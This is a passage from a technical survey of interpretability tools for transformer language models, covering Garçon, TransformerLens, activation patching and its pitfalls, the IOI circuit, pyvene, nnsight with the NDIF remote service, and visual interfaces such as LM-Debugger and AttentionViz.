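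A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that newer studies still present attention patterns but more often back them up with causal tests. They add that current mechanistic research rarely mentions causality, so the change is far from complete. Kadem and Zheng still recommend visualization for forming hypotheses. Observation and intervention seem to have developed side by side from the start, and viewers probably spread faster because the shared model library already supplied the numbers they needed.

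## Garçon and TransformerLens, 2021–2026

Vig and colleagues had to write their own code to copy activations between runs for their 2020 experiment on gender bias. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to run such experiments every day on much larger models, so they built a general tool called Garçon. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published a description of it, *Garcon*, on 22 December 2021, alongside a long theoretical paper on how attention heads work together.

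### Garçon

Researchers can attach PyTorch hooks to a small model in a notebook. This doesn't work for a model that is too large for one computer, because the notebook has no simple way to reach activations on the other machines. Garçon runs the model on a server and lets researchers control it from a notebook as if it were local.

Garçon names points inside the model, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` for the feed-forward neurons of layer 4. The researcher writes a short hook function, attaches it to one of these points and runs the model. The function can save the activation there, or something computed from it, and can return a replacement. If it returns nothing, the activation is unchanged. Researchers can use the same mechanism to read an activation, ablate a neuron or run experiments that Garçon's developers did not anticipate.

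Elhage and colleagues call these functions "probes" and the places where they attach "probe points". These probes are hooks and are unrelated to probing classifiers.

Garçon sends the researcher's function to the server, where it can reduce the data before returning anything. Recording every activation for later lookup would have been simpler for users, but Elhage and colleagues rejected that design because a large model produces far too much data. They used Garçon, for example, to find the text that most strongly activates each neuron. Even GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so a million tokens produce about 37 billion activations. A function that keeps only the ten highest values for each neuron stores fewer than 370,000.

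Garçon also saved time on models small enough for a notebook. Loading a model can be slow, and a shared server needs to load it only once. Elhage and colleagues paid attention to the "time to first plot", a phrase they took from Julia programmers. By the end of 2021, they used Garçon for nearly all their interpretability work. The code was only about 1,000 lines, but it depended on Anthropic's own systems, so other laboratories could copy the idea but not simply install the tool.

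### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Garçon, left Anthropic to do independent research and found no similar tool outside the company. In 2022 he wrote an open-source library, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens. He writes in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that there was excellent free software for using and training language models but very little for studying their internals. He wanted to minimize the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. He took the main features from Garçon but designed the library for small models that one person can run in a notebook.

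Most work with TransformerLens uses two functions. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on a text and returns the logits and a cache of all the activations. For a 33-token sentence and GPT-2 small, for example, the cache holds the first layer's attention weights as 12 grids of 33 × 33 numbers, one per head. Storing every activation takes a lot of memory for long texts or large models, so the user can also choose which activations to keep and stop the run after a given layer.

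TransformerLens has no visualizations of its own, so in the demonstration Nanda passes the attention grids to CircuitsVis, a library by Alan Cooney that builds on Anthropic's PySvelte. CircuitsVis shows each head's grid as a thumbnail, and the user can point at a head or token to see it in more detail. The display is much like BertViz's, but the user can also give it attention weights from a modified run of the model.

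The second function, `run_with_hooks`, makes such changes. The user supplies the name of an activation and a function that alters it. TransformerLens attaches the function for one run and then removes it. Nanda demonstrates this by setting the value vectors of one head in the first layer to zero. The explanation calls this head 7, but the code ablates head 8. The model's average loss on the 33-token sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45, so the model gives the correct next token about a quarter of the probability it gave before (e^−1.45 ≈ 0.23). This shows that the head matters for this sentence, but not what it does. Some of the increase may also come from using zero, a value the later layers may never normally receive.

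Ordinary PyTorch hooks can do some of this, but they attach to the input or output of a whole layer. TransformerLens puts a hook point at each step inside the layer, including the queries, keys, values and attention weights, so the user can overwrite a head's attention weights without changing its values. As with ordinary PyTorch hooks, if a hook function crashes partway through a run, the hook may stay attached and silently affect every later experiment.

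Hooks can also measure without changing anything. Nanda uses them to look for *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" occurred earlier in an article, an induction head at a later "Michael" attends to "Jordan", the token that followed the first "Michael". Nanda gives GPT-2 small 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. An induction head in the second half should attend 49 tokens back, and head 5 in layer 5 does so strongly. Since the tokens are random, neither grammar nor meaning can explain the pattern. He then repeats the test on DistilGPT-2 by reusing the code with a different model name.

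### A question that attention pictures cannot answer

The best-known study from the library's early days is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which used EasyTransformer to find out how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

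A viewer would show several heads in the last layers that attend from "to" to "Mary". Some of them supply the answer, but two others lower the logit of the name they attend to. The lines would look alike for both kinds of head, so a user might conclude that all of them supply the answer. The viewer also wouldn't show why the heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", which depends on other heads in earlier layers. To find out what the heads do and what they depend on, Wang and colleagues had to change activations and measure the effect.

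### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. In Nanda's demonstration, both prompts begin with John and Mary having gone to a store. The clean prompt ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". The corrupted prompt replaces "Mary gave" with "John gave", so the answer becomes "Mary". The measure is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", which should be positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one.

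The user runs the clean prompt with `run_with_cache` to save its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt with a hook that overwrites one activation with the saved value. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, and 2 on the corrupted prompt with the patch. The share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

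Nanda's real values were 4.276 for the clean prompt and −2.738 for the corrupted one. He patched the residual stream at one position before one layer, and repeated this for all 17 positions and 12 layers, making 204 runs. In the early layers, only the patch at the second "Mary" had an effect, because no other token differs between the prompts. From about layers 7 and 8 on, the effect moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction, so the heads in those layers carry the information there from the repeated name.

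A score of 75% is good evidence that the patched activation can move this prediction most of the way from one answer to the other, even though the model is reading the corrupted prompt. It is easy to read more into the score than that, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains several ways to misinterpret such results.

Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. It doesn't show that the model *needs* the activation. To test that, the user has to do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into a clean run, called noising. The two tests can give different results, for example when component C produces the output and either requires both A and B or works with either one.

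| How C depends on A and B | Denoising one component restores the behaviour for | Noising one component breaks the behaviour for |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | C only | A, B and C |
| Needs either one | A, B and C | C only |

Someone who used only denoising would miss A and B in the first row, and someone who used only noising would miss them in the second.

The percentages also don't measure each component's share of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because its clean value reflects everything that earlier components did in the clean run. The head was essential to computing that value, yet patching the head alone restores nothing if the corrupted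 prompt contains neither word. Two activations along one path could also each recover 75%, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

Patching does not reveal components that respond to what the two prompts have in common. Both of Nanda's prompts call for a name, so a head that detects this has much the same activation in each and scores close to zero, even though the model needs it for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ in small ways for exploration, and a wide variety of changes for checking a finished explanation.

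The measure can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so badly that both names get the same logit, the logit difference is 0 and the formula gives (0 + 1) / 4 = 25% recovered, though the patch has restored no information about the right answer. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. It found that results are sensitive to such choices, so a patching score means little unless the researcher also reports the prompts and the measure.

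### Direct logit attribution

Patching every head in a model takes many runs. Direct logit attribution needs only one, because the final residual stream is the sum of everything that the embeddings, heads and feed-forward blocks have added to it. Leaving normalization aside, the difference between two logits is

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) · (w_Mary − w_John)

where each h is what one component adds at the last position and each w is the output matrix's vector for that name. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, each component gets its own score.

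For example, let w_Mary − w_John be (2, −1). A head that adds (2, 1) gets a score of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. A second head adds (0, 1) and gets −1, and a feed-forward block adds (1, 1) and gets 1. The scores sum to 3, the same as the score of the total vector, (3, 3). Direct logit attribution scores each component separately, whereas the logit lens, which Ecco displays, uses their running total after each layer.

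The method includes the value vectors that attention viewers leave out, and it would separate the heads that raise Mary's logit from those that lower it. But it measures only a component's direct contribution to the output. A head in layer 7 that determines where a head in layer 9 attends may score near zero, even if the answer depends on it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that the method becomes less accurate for components far from the output, and they think this is why researchers who used it found compensating components only in late layers.

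Normalization also complicates direct logit attribution. GPT-2 divides the final vector by its standard deviation before computing the logits, and direct logit attribution treats that divisor as fixed. Suppose two components contribute 6 and 2 before the division and the divisor is 2. Their scores are 3 and 1, and the logit difference is 4. If deleting the first component shrinks the divisor to 1, the second contributes 2, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of the expected 3. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 without this normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they point out that attribution and deletion give the same direct effect in such models.

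### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

The normalization step, called LayerNorm, comes before every attention and feed-forward block as well as before the output. It has four parts, which TransformerLens's notes, *further comments*, write out for a vector x:

1. Subtract the mean of x's entries: x₁ = x − mean(x).
2. Divide by the standard deviation: x₂ = x₁ / std(x).
3. Multiply each entry by a learned scale: x₃ = x₂ ⊙ w.
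4. Add a learned shift: x₄ = x₃ + b.

A matrix W and a bias B always come next, for instance to compute a query. The last two parts can therefore disappear into them:

x₄W + B = (x₂ ⊙ w + b)W + B = x₂(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

Here diag(w) is a matrix with the entries of w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. TransformerLens replaces W with diag(w)W and B with bW + B, and then drops the scale and the shift. For example, let x₂ = (1, −1), w = (2, 3), b = (0.5, 0) and B = 1, and let W be a single column with entries 1 and 2. The original steps give x₄ = (2.5, −3) and a result of 2.5 − 6 + 1 = −2.5. After folding, the column has entries 2 and 6 and the bias is 1.5, so the result is 2 − 6 + 1.5 = −2.5.

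The division in step 2 can't be folded because it isn't linear, since doubling x leaves the result unchanged. The subtraction in step 1 can be done earlier. If a block adds (4, 2, 0) to the residual stream, the next LayerNorm will subtract the mean of 2, so TransformerLens adjusts the block's weights to add (2, 0, −2) instead.

TransformerLens centres the output matrix for a different reason. For any input, this subtracts the same number c from every logit z, and the softmax cancels it:

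exp(zᵢ − c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − c) = e⁻ᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (e⁻ᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Centring changes logits of 5, 3 and 1 to 2, 0 and −2, and both sets give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A head that adds 3 to every logit would seem to favour "Mary" if one looked only at Mary's logit before centring, but after centring its contribution is zero. Centring does not change the difference between any two logits.

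None of this changes the model's predictions, apart from rounding, but it can reveal things that were hard to see before. Moving the shift of the final LayerNorm into the output bias shows that GPT-2 small has a fixed preference for common tokens over rare ones. The bias is 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary", which makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely before the prompt has any effect. This 1.3 difference is roughly a third of the whole effect in the IOI task. It cancels out of the patching formula because it is present in all three runs, but an explanation of one prompt's logit difference by the heads alone would be off by 1.3. It averages out when the names are random, as they were in the work of Wang and colleagues.

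### The IOI circuit and later tests of it

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary patching of a head affects everything after it. Path patching changes the head's output only along chosen routes, for example straight to the logits or to another head's queries. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They found this sequence:

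1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Others do the same through the induction mechanism.
2. At the last position, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John". They write information into the queries of later heads, which makes those heads avoid "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

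They tested the steps individually. When they patched the path from the heads in step 2 to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to "John". To test whether the name movers copy names, they passed the residual stream at different names through each head's value and output matrices. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

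The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average outputs, the logit difference was 87% of the original. A smaller circuit, without the heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. So a circuit can score well without being complete. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem, because leaving out heads that lower the right name's logit can make up for missing some that raise it.

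When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, most of which had done little before, were now supplying the name. They then looked for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads produced no large gap, but with a deliberate search they found one of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. They reported that the circuit fails this test.

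The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

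Two papers from the autumn of 2026 re-examine the IOI circuit's weaknesses. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether the circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that always picked the right one would match all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors. The IOI circuit comes close to this, agreeing with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding heads at 63 more positions raised the second figure to about 75% on new prompts and lowered the first by less than half a point. So the circuit explains how the model succeeds at the task much better than it explains what the model does with a particular sentence.

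Ahmad and colleagues offer a new explanation for the heads that seemed to take over after an ablation. They propose that some components always oppose another component in proportion to its signal, and that ablating it removes this opposition without switching anything on. They write a component's contribution as own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the other component's signal: 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. For example, if own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1.5 normally and +0.5 after the ablation, so an experimenter who saw only those two numbers would call it a backup.

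They tested this by varying λ in steps, which a single ablation can't do. Most of their evidence comes from four larger models judging statements true or false, where 68 of 81 units followed the straight line. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven pushed in the opposite direction. The other three did not fit, so backup heads of the kind Wang and colleagues described may still exist. But the result should make researchers careful with ablation scores, since the effect of removing a component includes both what it did and what the components opposing it stop doing.

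### Version 3.0

Nanda had written a single transformer that could imitate many models. To add GPT-Neo or Llama, a contributor converted its weights to TransformerLens's format and extended the shared code to cover any differences in design. This helped researchers a lot, because code written for one model worked on another. The drawback was an implementation full of special cases, which TransformerLens itself described as difficult to read. The copy could also behave differently from the original, so it had to be checked. Mixtral, for example, sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which blocks it selects. TransformerLens's *Special Cases* reports a small typical error, about 0.002, in that model's logits at half precision.

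New models appeared faster than volunteers could reimplement them. When Bryce Meyer took over as main maintainer, he asked roughly a dozen users about their experience, and missing models were one of the most common complaints. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he listed three possible remedies, including a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, but thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer.

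Version 3.0, which Jonah Larson released on 17 April 2026, is such a wrapper. Its new class, TransformerBridge, leaves the Hugging Face model unchanged. An adapter for each architecture records where the model keeps its embeddings, attention, feed-forward blocks and normalization, and TransformerBridge attaches hook points to these components, using the same names across architectures. According to Larson, the release initially supported about 9,000 models across 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. By June the project listed more than 50 architectures.

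Adapters reduce the work but don't eliminate it. Many models compute attention with fast code that never produces the full grid of weights, so an adapter may have to switch the model to a slower method before a hook can read them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* shows this for one model family. A test suite compares each wrapped model's output with the original's. At the release, some of the old class's options were still missing, including the one for spreading a model over several graphics processors. Larson was also developing a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft new adapters.

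TransformerBridge no longer folds or centres weights by default. Its activations now match those of the Hugging Face model, which makes them easier to compare with results from other software. However, a notebook that relied on folding for direct logit attribution may run without error but produce different scores. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model restores the old processing. Many newer models can't use all of this processing because they have RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. For these models, the centring of weights and the folding of shifts should be left out, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

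### Compared with the earlier toolkits

In most of the 2019–2021 toolkits, the user chose a sentence and a method and got back a picture or a list of scores. Garçon and TransformerLens instead give researchers the parts to build their own analyses.

| Tool | What it mainly offers | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Pictures of attention weights | The input |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Saliency maps and edited inputs | The input |
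| LIT | Linked displays for whole datasets | The input |
| NeuroX | Rankings of neurons | The input and the values of chosen neurons |
| TransformerLens | Access to activations during a run | The input and any activation with a hook point |

All of these toolkits needed a way to support many models. AllenNLP Interpret relied on AllenNLP's common interface, and LIT on descriptions that developers wrote. TransformerLens first tried to build every model into the library, then switched after about four years to adapters around code that Hugging Face maintains. It now depends more on Hugging Face but no longer needs its own copy of each new design.

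It is hard to tell how much research TransformerLens made possible. The project's page lists eight studies under "Research done involving TransformerLens", on subjects from modular arithmetic to automatic circuit discovery. Nanda is an author of five of them, so the list has the same weakness that Vig's own papers have as evidence for BertViz. The IOI study is more persuasive evidence because a separate group at Redwood Research carried it out, and it required hundreds of patching experiments of a kind no earlier toolkit supported.

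TransformerLens also requires more judgment from its users. Anyone who can load a model can get a picture from BertViz in a few lines of code. To run a patching experiment, users have to choose a pair of prompts, where to patch, which direction to patch in and what to measure, and the library will run the experiment even if they choose badly.

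## Shared and remote access to model internals, 2023–2026

A patching experiment in TransformerLens is Python code that usually runs on the researcher's own hardware. Others have to adapt that code to reuse the experiment, and nobody can run it on a model too large for their machines. The pyvene library, from Stanford University, stores an intervention as data that people can save and share. The nnsight library, from Northeastern University, can send an experiment to a server that already has the model in memory.

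### Interventions as configurations

In pyvene, the user describes an intervention in a short configuration that names the layer, the component (such as the output of a feed-forward block) and the type of change. The library then attaches the hooks to the original PyTorch model. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give GPT-2 the prompt "The capital of Spain is". They replace three entries of the first feed-forward block's output at the country's name with the values from the prompt "The capital of Italy is".

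One command uploads the configured model to the Hugging Face Hub, where others can download it. In this example, though, the user supplies the prompts, the token position and the three entries only when running the model, so anyone repeating the experiment needs those as well as the configuration.

Information about a country may not line up with single entries, so pyvene can also learn what to swap. The method, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023 as distributed alignment search, looks for a direction in the activation. For a single direction r, a vector of length 1, the swap is

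h_new = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base) r

For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (5, 0) and h_source = (0, 10). The base has a value of 3 along r, and the source has a value of 8. The swap adds 5r = (3, 4) to the base and gives (8, 4), which has a value of 8 along r and the same component perpendicular to r as the base. Training adjusts r, but not the model's parameters, until the swap makes the model output "Rome" for the question about Spain.

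Wu and colleagues compared such a trained swap with a probing classifier in the open model Pythia-6.9B. The prompts had the form "Sarah walked because", with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model always continued with the expected pronoun. At each layer and position, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun and a one-direction swap to change it. The probe was 100% accurate almost everywhere, but the swap worked in fewer places. A probe can therefore detect gender where changing it does not affect the pronoun.

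Because the swap is trained only to produce the wanted answer, it may use a direction that can control the pronoun but has little to do with how the model normally chooses it. One template and 57 names are also a narrow basis for conclusions about gender in the model.

pyvene supports recurrent networks too, which are awkward for ordinary hooks. A recurrent network uses the same component once per word, so a hook on that component fires at every word. pyvene counts the calls and changes only the chosen one. Its main limit is efficiency on large models, and in 2024 Wu and colleagues had still to work out how to spread interventions over several GPUs (the processors that run most language models) or several machines.

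### A short trace in nnsight

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, designed nnsight so that the experiment and the model can be on different machines. The user writes the experiment inside a tracing block. This one adapts an example from their paper, with Llama 3.1 8B already assigned to `lm`:

```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    acts = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input
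    old = acts[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]].save()
    acts[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = lm.output.save()
```

The second line refers to the feed-forward neurons of layer 16. The third line saves the values of three of them at the last token, and the fourth sets those three to 10. The fifth saves the model's output after the change. In Fiotto-Kaufman's example, activating these neurons reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

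In the 2024 design, nnsight records these operations first and runs them only after the block ends. `acts` is a placeholder for a value that doesn't exist yet, and each operation on it adds a node to an *intervention graph*. By the end of the block, the graph describes the whole experiment. If `remote=True` is set, nnsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to the server, which runs the model up to layer 16, reads and changes the value there, finishes the run and returns `old` and `result`. Otherwise, nnsight attaches hooks to the local model and runs the graph there. The `save()` calls are needed because nnsight deletes every other intermediate value once no later step needs it.

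The graph can't contain a loop. Within one run, a value from layer 5 can change layer 20, but not the reverse, because the value from layer 20 depends on layer 5. Using a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 takes two runs, which nnsight can send as one request.

Activation patching takes one line of code inside the block. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put a prompt about the Colosseum and another about the Louvre in one batch, then copy the layer 5 activation at the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Louvre". The model then outputs Rome as the location of the Louvre.

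### Why the server receives a graph

The server belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its users are strangers to one another, unlike the Anthropic staff who used Garçon. Garçon's server accepts arbitrary code, which could in principle read another user's data or alter the model for the next user. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore consider it unsafe for several users to share a model this way, and write that each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model.

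Giving each user a separate copy of a large model is expensive. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 GB at two bytes each, so the weights alone fill more than ten GPUs with 80 GB of memory. Twenty users would need over 200 of these GPUs to run their own copies, but they can share one copy on the same number of GPUs that a single user would need.

An intervention graph makes sharing easier because it lists operations and their connections, which the server can inspect before it runs anything. nnsight covers 217 basic PyTorch operations, enough for most experiments. NDIF applies a user's changes to one request without altering the underlying model, and gives users a copy of the parameters. In the 2024 version, users of the same model took turns.

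This design is sensible, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested its speed and not its resistance to attack. A graph of permitted operations could still take an enormous amount of computing time to run.

### Which models researchers study

To find out whether researchers needed such a service, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' primer on transformers. They removed surveys, work from before 2019 and papers without experiments on open transformer models, which left 184. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. When a model had no published score, as with most BERT-style models, they estimated one from the scores of similarly sized models.

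Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure are partly to blame. For models above about 70 billion parameters, researchers usually have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiments to that setup. But some models of about 7 billion parameters score well above 40% and fit on one GPU, so hardware can't fully explain why so many papers stayed below that score. Researchers may also prefer small models because experiments finish quickly, or because they can build on earlier results such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The survey doesn't show how much each reason contributed. It also depends on one primer's choice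 of papers, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were building a service for large models when they conducted it.

*NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract for neuroscientists, repeats the claim that computing costs limit most studies to small models. It recommends large language models as stand-ins for brains, in which recording or changing all activity in fine detail is still impossible.

### How fast remote experiments are

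Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI sentences and repeated each measurement 128 times. They first compared four libraries on one machine with four H100 GPUs. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds in all four. TransformerLens, which did not yet have TransformerBridge, took 20.6 seconds to load the model, while the others took 4.5 to 6.0 seconds, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. It was also slower at patching the older GPT-2 XL, at 0.21 seconds against about 0.07.

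They then compared nnsight on the researcher's own allocation of GPUs with nnsight on NDIF. The times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own GPUs | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own GPUs | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

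Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and up. This is true only if loading time is included. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size, so the advantage shrinks with each run. With the 66-billion-parameter model, a researcher saves about 23 seconds on loading but loses 0.85 seconds on each patching run, so after about 27 runs their own GPUs would have been faster. A sweep like Nanda's, with 204 runs, would finish sooner on local hardware. NDIF mainly benefits people who don't have such hardware.

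The last comparison was with Petals, a service in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction on the same GPU. NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals sends the activations to the user's computer for editing and then back again. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, with a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the activations total about 5.2 MB, which takes nearly 0.09 seconds to send each way at the test network's 60 MB per second. NDIF can edit the activations on the server and return only the 32 logit differences.

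### Changes in 2025 and 2026

nnsight no longer works quite as the paper describes. In newer versions, the code in a tracing block runs as ordinary Python in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. NDIF's *nnsight*, the project page for version 0.8.4, tells users to write their steps in the order in which the model performs them. This makes experiments easier to write, since an `if` statement can depend on an actual activation. It also weakens the paper's case for safe sharing. If NDIF runs users' Python code in this way, it has to restrict that code by some means other than a graph of known operations.

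The library now also has wrappers for image generators and for vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. According to the release notes (NNsight, 2026), version 0.5.14 improved vLLM support and redesigned the progress display for remote jobs.

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one, while anyone can use nnsight on their own hardware. Published examples remotely run the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to try "hot-swapping", which would make more models and training checkpoints available. It planned to let users load any model from Hugging Face in a later release.

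That October, NDIF opened a public test of Workbench, a website for studying a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. Posts by NDIF (2025) from the same period also feature research that used causal mediation analysis, the method from Vig's study of gender bias, to examine words that span several tokens. The posts don't show how many studies needed the service. Repeating the 2024 survey would give better evidence, because it could show whether the gap in model size has narrowed.

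### The designs compared

| | TransformerLens | Garçon | pyvene | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The user | Anthropic | The user | The user or NDIF |
| Whose implementation | Its own at first, Hugging Face's since version 3.0 | Anthropic's | The original PyTorch model | The original PyTorch model |
| How the user writes an intervention | A hook function for a named point | A hook function that goes to the server | A configuration, plus prompts and positions | Python code in a tracing block |
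| What is hard to do | Study models too large for the user's hardware | Use it outside Anthropic | Work efficiently with very large models | Reuse code on a model whose parts have other names |

nnsight keeps each model's original module names. The first layer is `transformer.h[0]` in GPT-2 and `model.layers[0]` in Llama, so an experiment written for one fails on the other until the user changes the names. TransformerLens uses the same names for both.

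Zhengxuan Wu has built a version of pyvene on top of nnsight, combining pyvene's configurations with nnsight's access to the model.

### Open weights and closed models

All of these experiments require someone to have the model's weights. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can read and replace activations, compute gradients and train probes, either on their own machines or through a service such as NDIF. NDIF points out that outsiders can only send inputs to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and receive outputs. Anthropic's own researchers, who use Garçon, don't have this restriction.

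A company could offer more access without publishing its weights. In *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, Bau Lab, the group behind NDIF, proposes that researchers run nnsight experiments on models that stay in their owners' custody. The lab presents this as a compromise between closed models, which concentrate knowledge in a few companies, and open models, which it argues come with too little accountability for their harmful effects.

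Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider the arrangement technically feasible, but it would need stricter rules than NDIF has. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters, which would be unacceptable to a company that wants to keep them secret. They also warn that access to a model's internals can help people exploit its weaknesses. For now, outsiders who want to check a claim about a closed model's internals have to look for the same mechanism in an open model, and failing to find it there would leave the claim undecided.

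## Visual interfaces for heads, features and circuits, 2022–2026

Users of pyvene and nnsight write code and decide what to plot. Other researchers kept building visual interfaces, which from 2022 began to show what the first attention viewers had left out, starting with the feed-forward blocks.

### Feed-forward blocks, many sentences and whole paths

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, split the output of a feed-forward block into one term per neuron:

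FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here m₁ is the first neuron's activation for the current token, and v₁ is a fixed vector from the block's second matrix. Multiplying v₁ by the model's output matrix gives the tokens that v₁ promotes, much as the logit lens decodes a hidden state. For each layer, LM-Debugger lists the ten largest terms and the most likely tokens before and after the block. Users can also search all the vectors by keyword and switch any of them off (m = 0) or on (m set to the largest value in that layer).

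GPT-2 completes "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for words such as "software", chose two vectors out of about 98,000 and switched them on. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". They conclude that the tool can fix undesirable predictions. But the two vectors may also make software words more likely in other sentences, and they don't remove whatever links "wife" to "nurse" in the model. Running "My husband is working as a" with the same vectors switched on would show whether the difference between the two prompts had shrunk.

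Unlike LM-Debugger, which leaves out attention, *AttentionViz* shows only attention, for about 200 sentences at once. It projects a head's queries and keys into a shared map of two or three dimensions, where a query should lie close to the keys it attends to. Two adjustments bring queries and keys closer together without changing any attention weight. The first adds the same vector to every key, which changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. The second multiplies every query by a number c and divides every key by c, which leaves their dot products unchanged. With c = 3, for example, a query of length 1 and a key of length 9 both get length 3.

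Distance then follows the dot product fairly well, with an average rank correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2 (−1 would be perfect). These figures seem to describe the vectors before flattening, which adds further distortion. One expert who liked the spirals still asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Like BertViz, the map leaves out value vectors.

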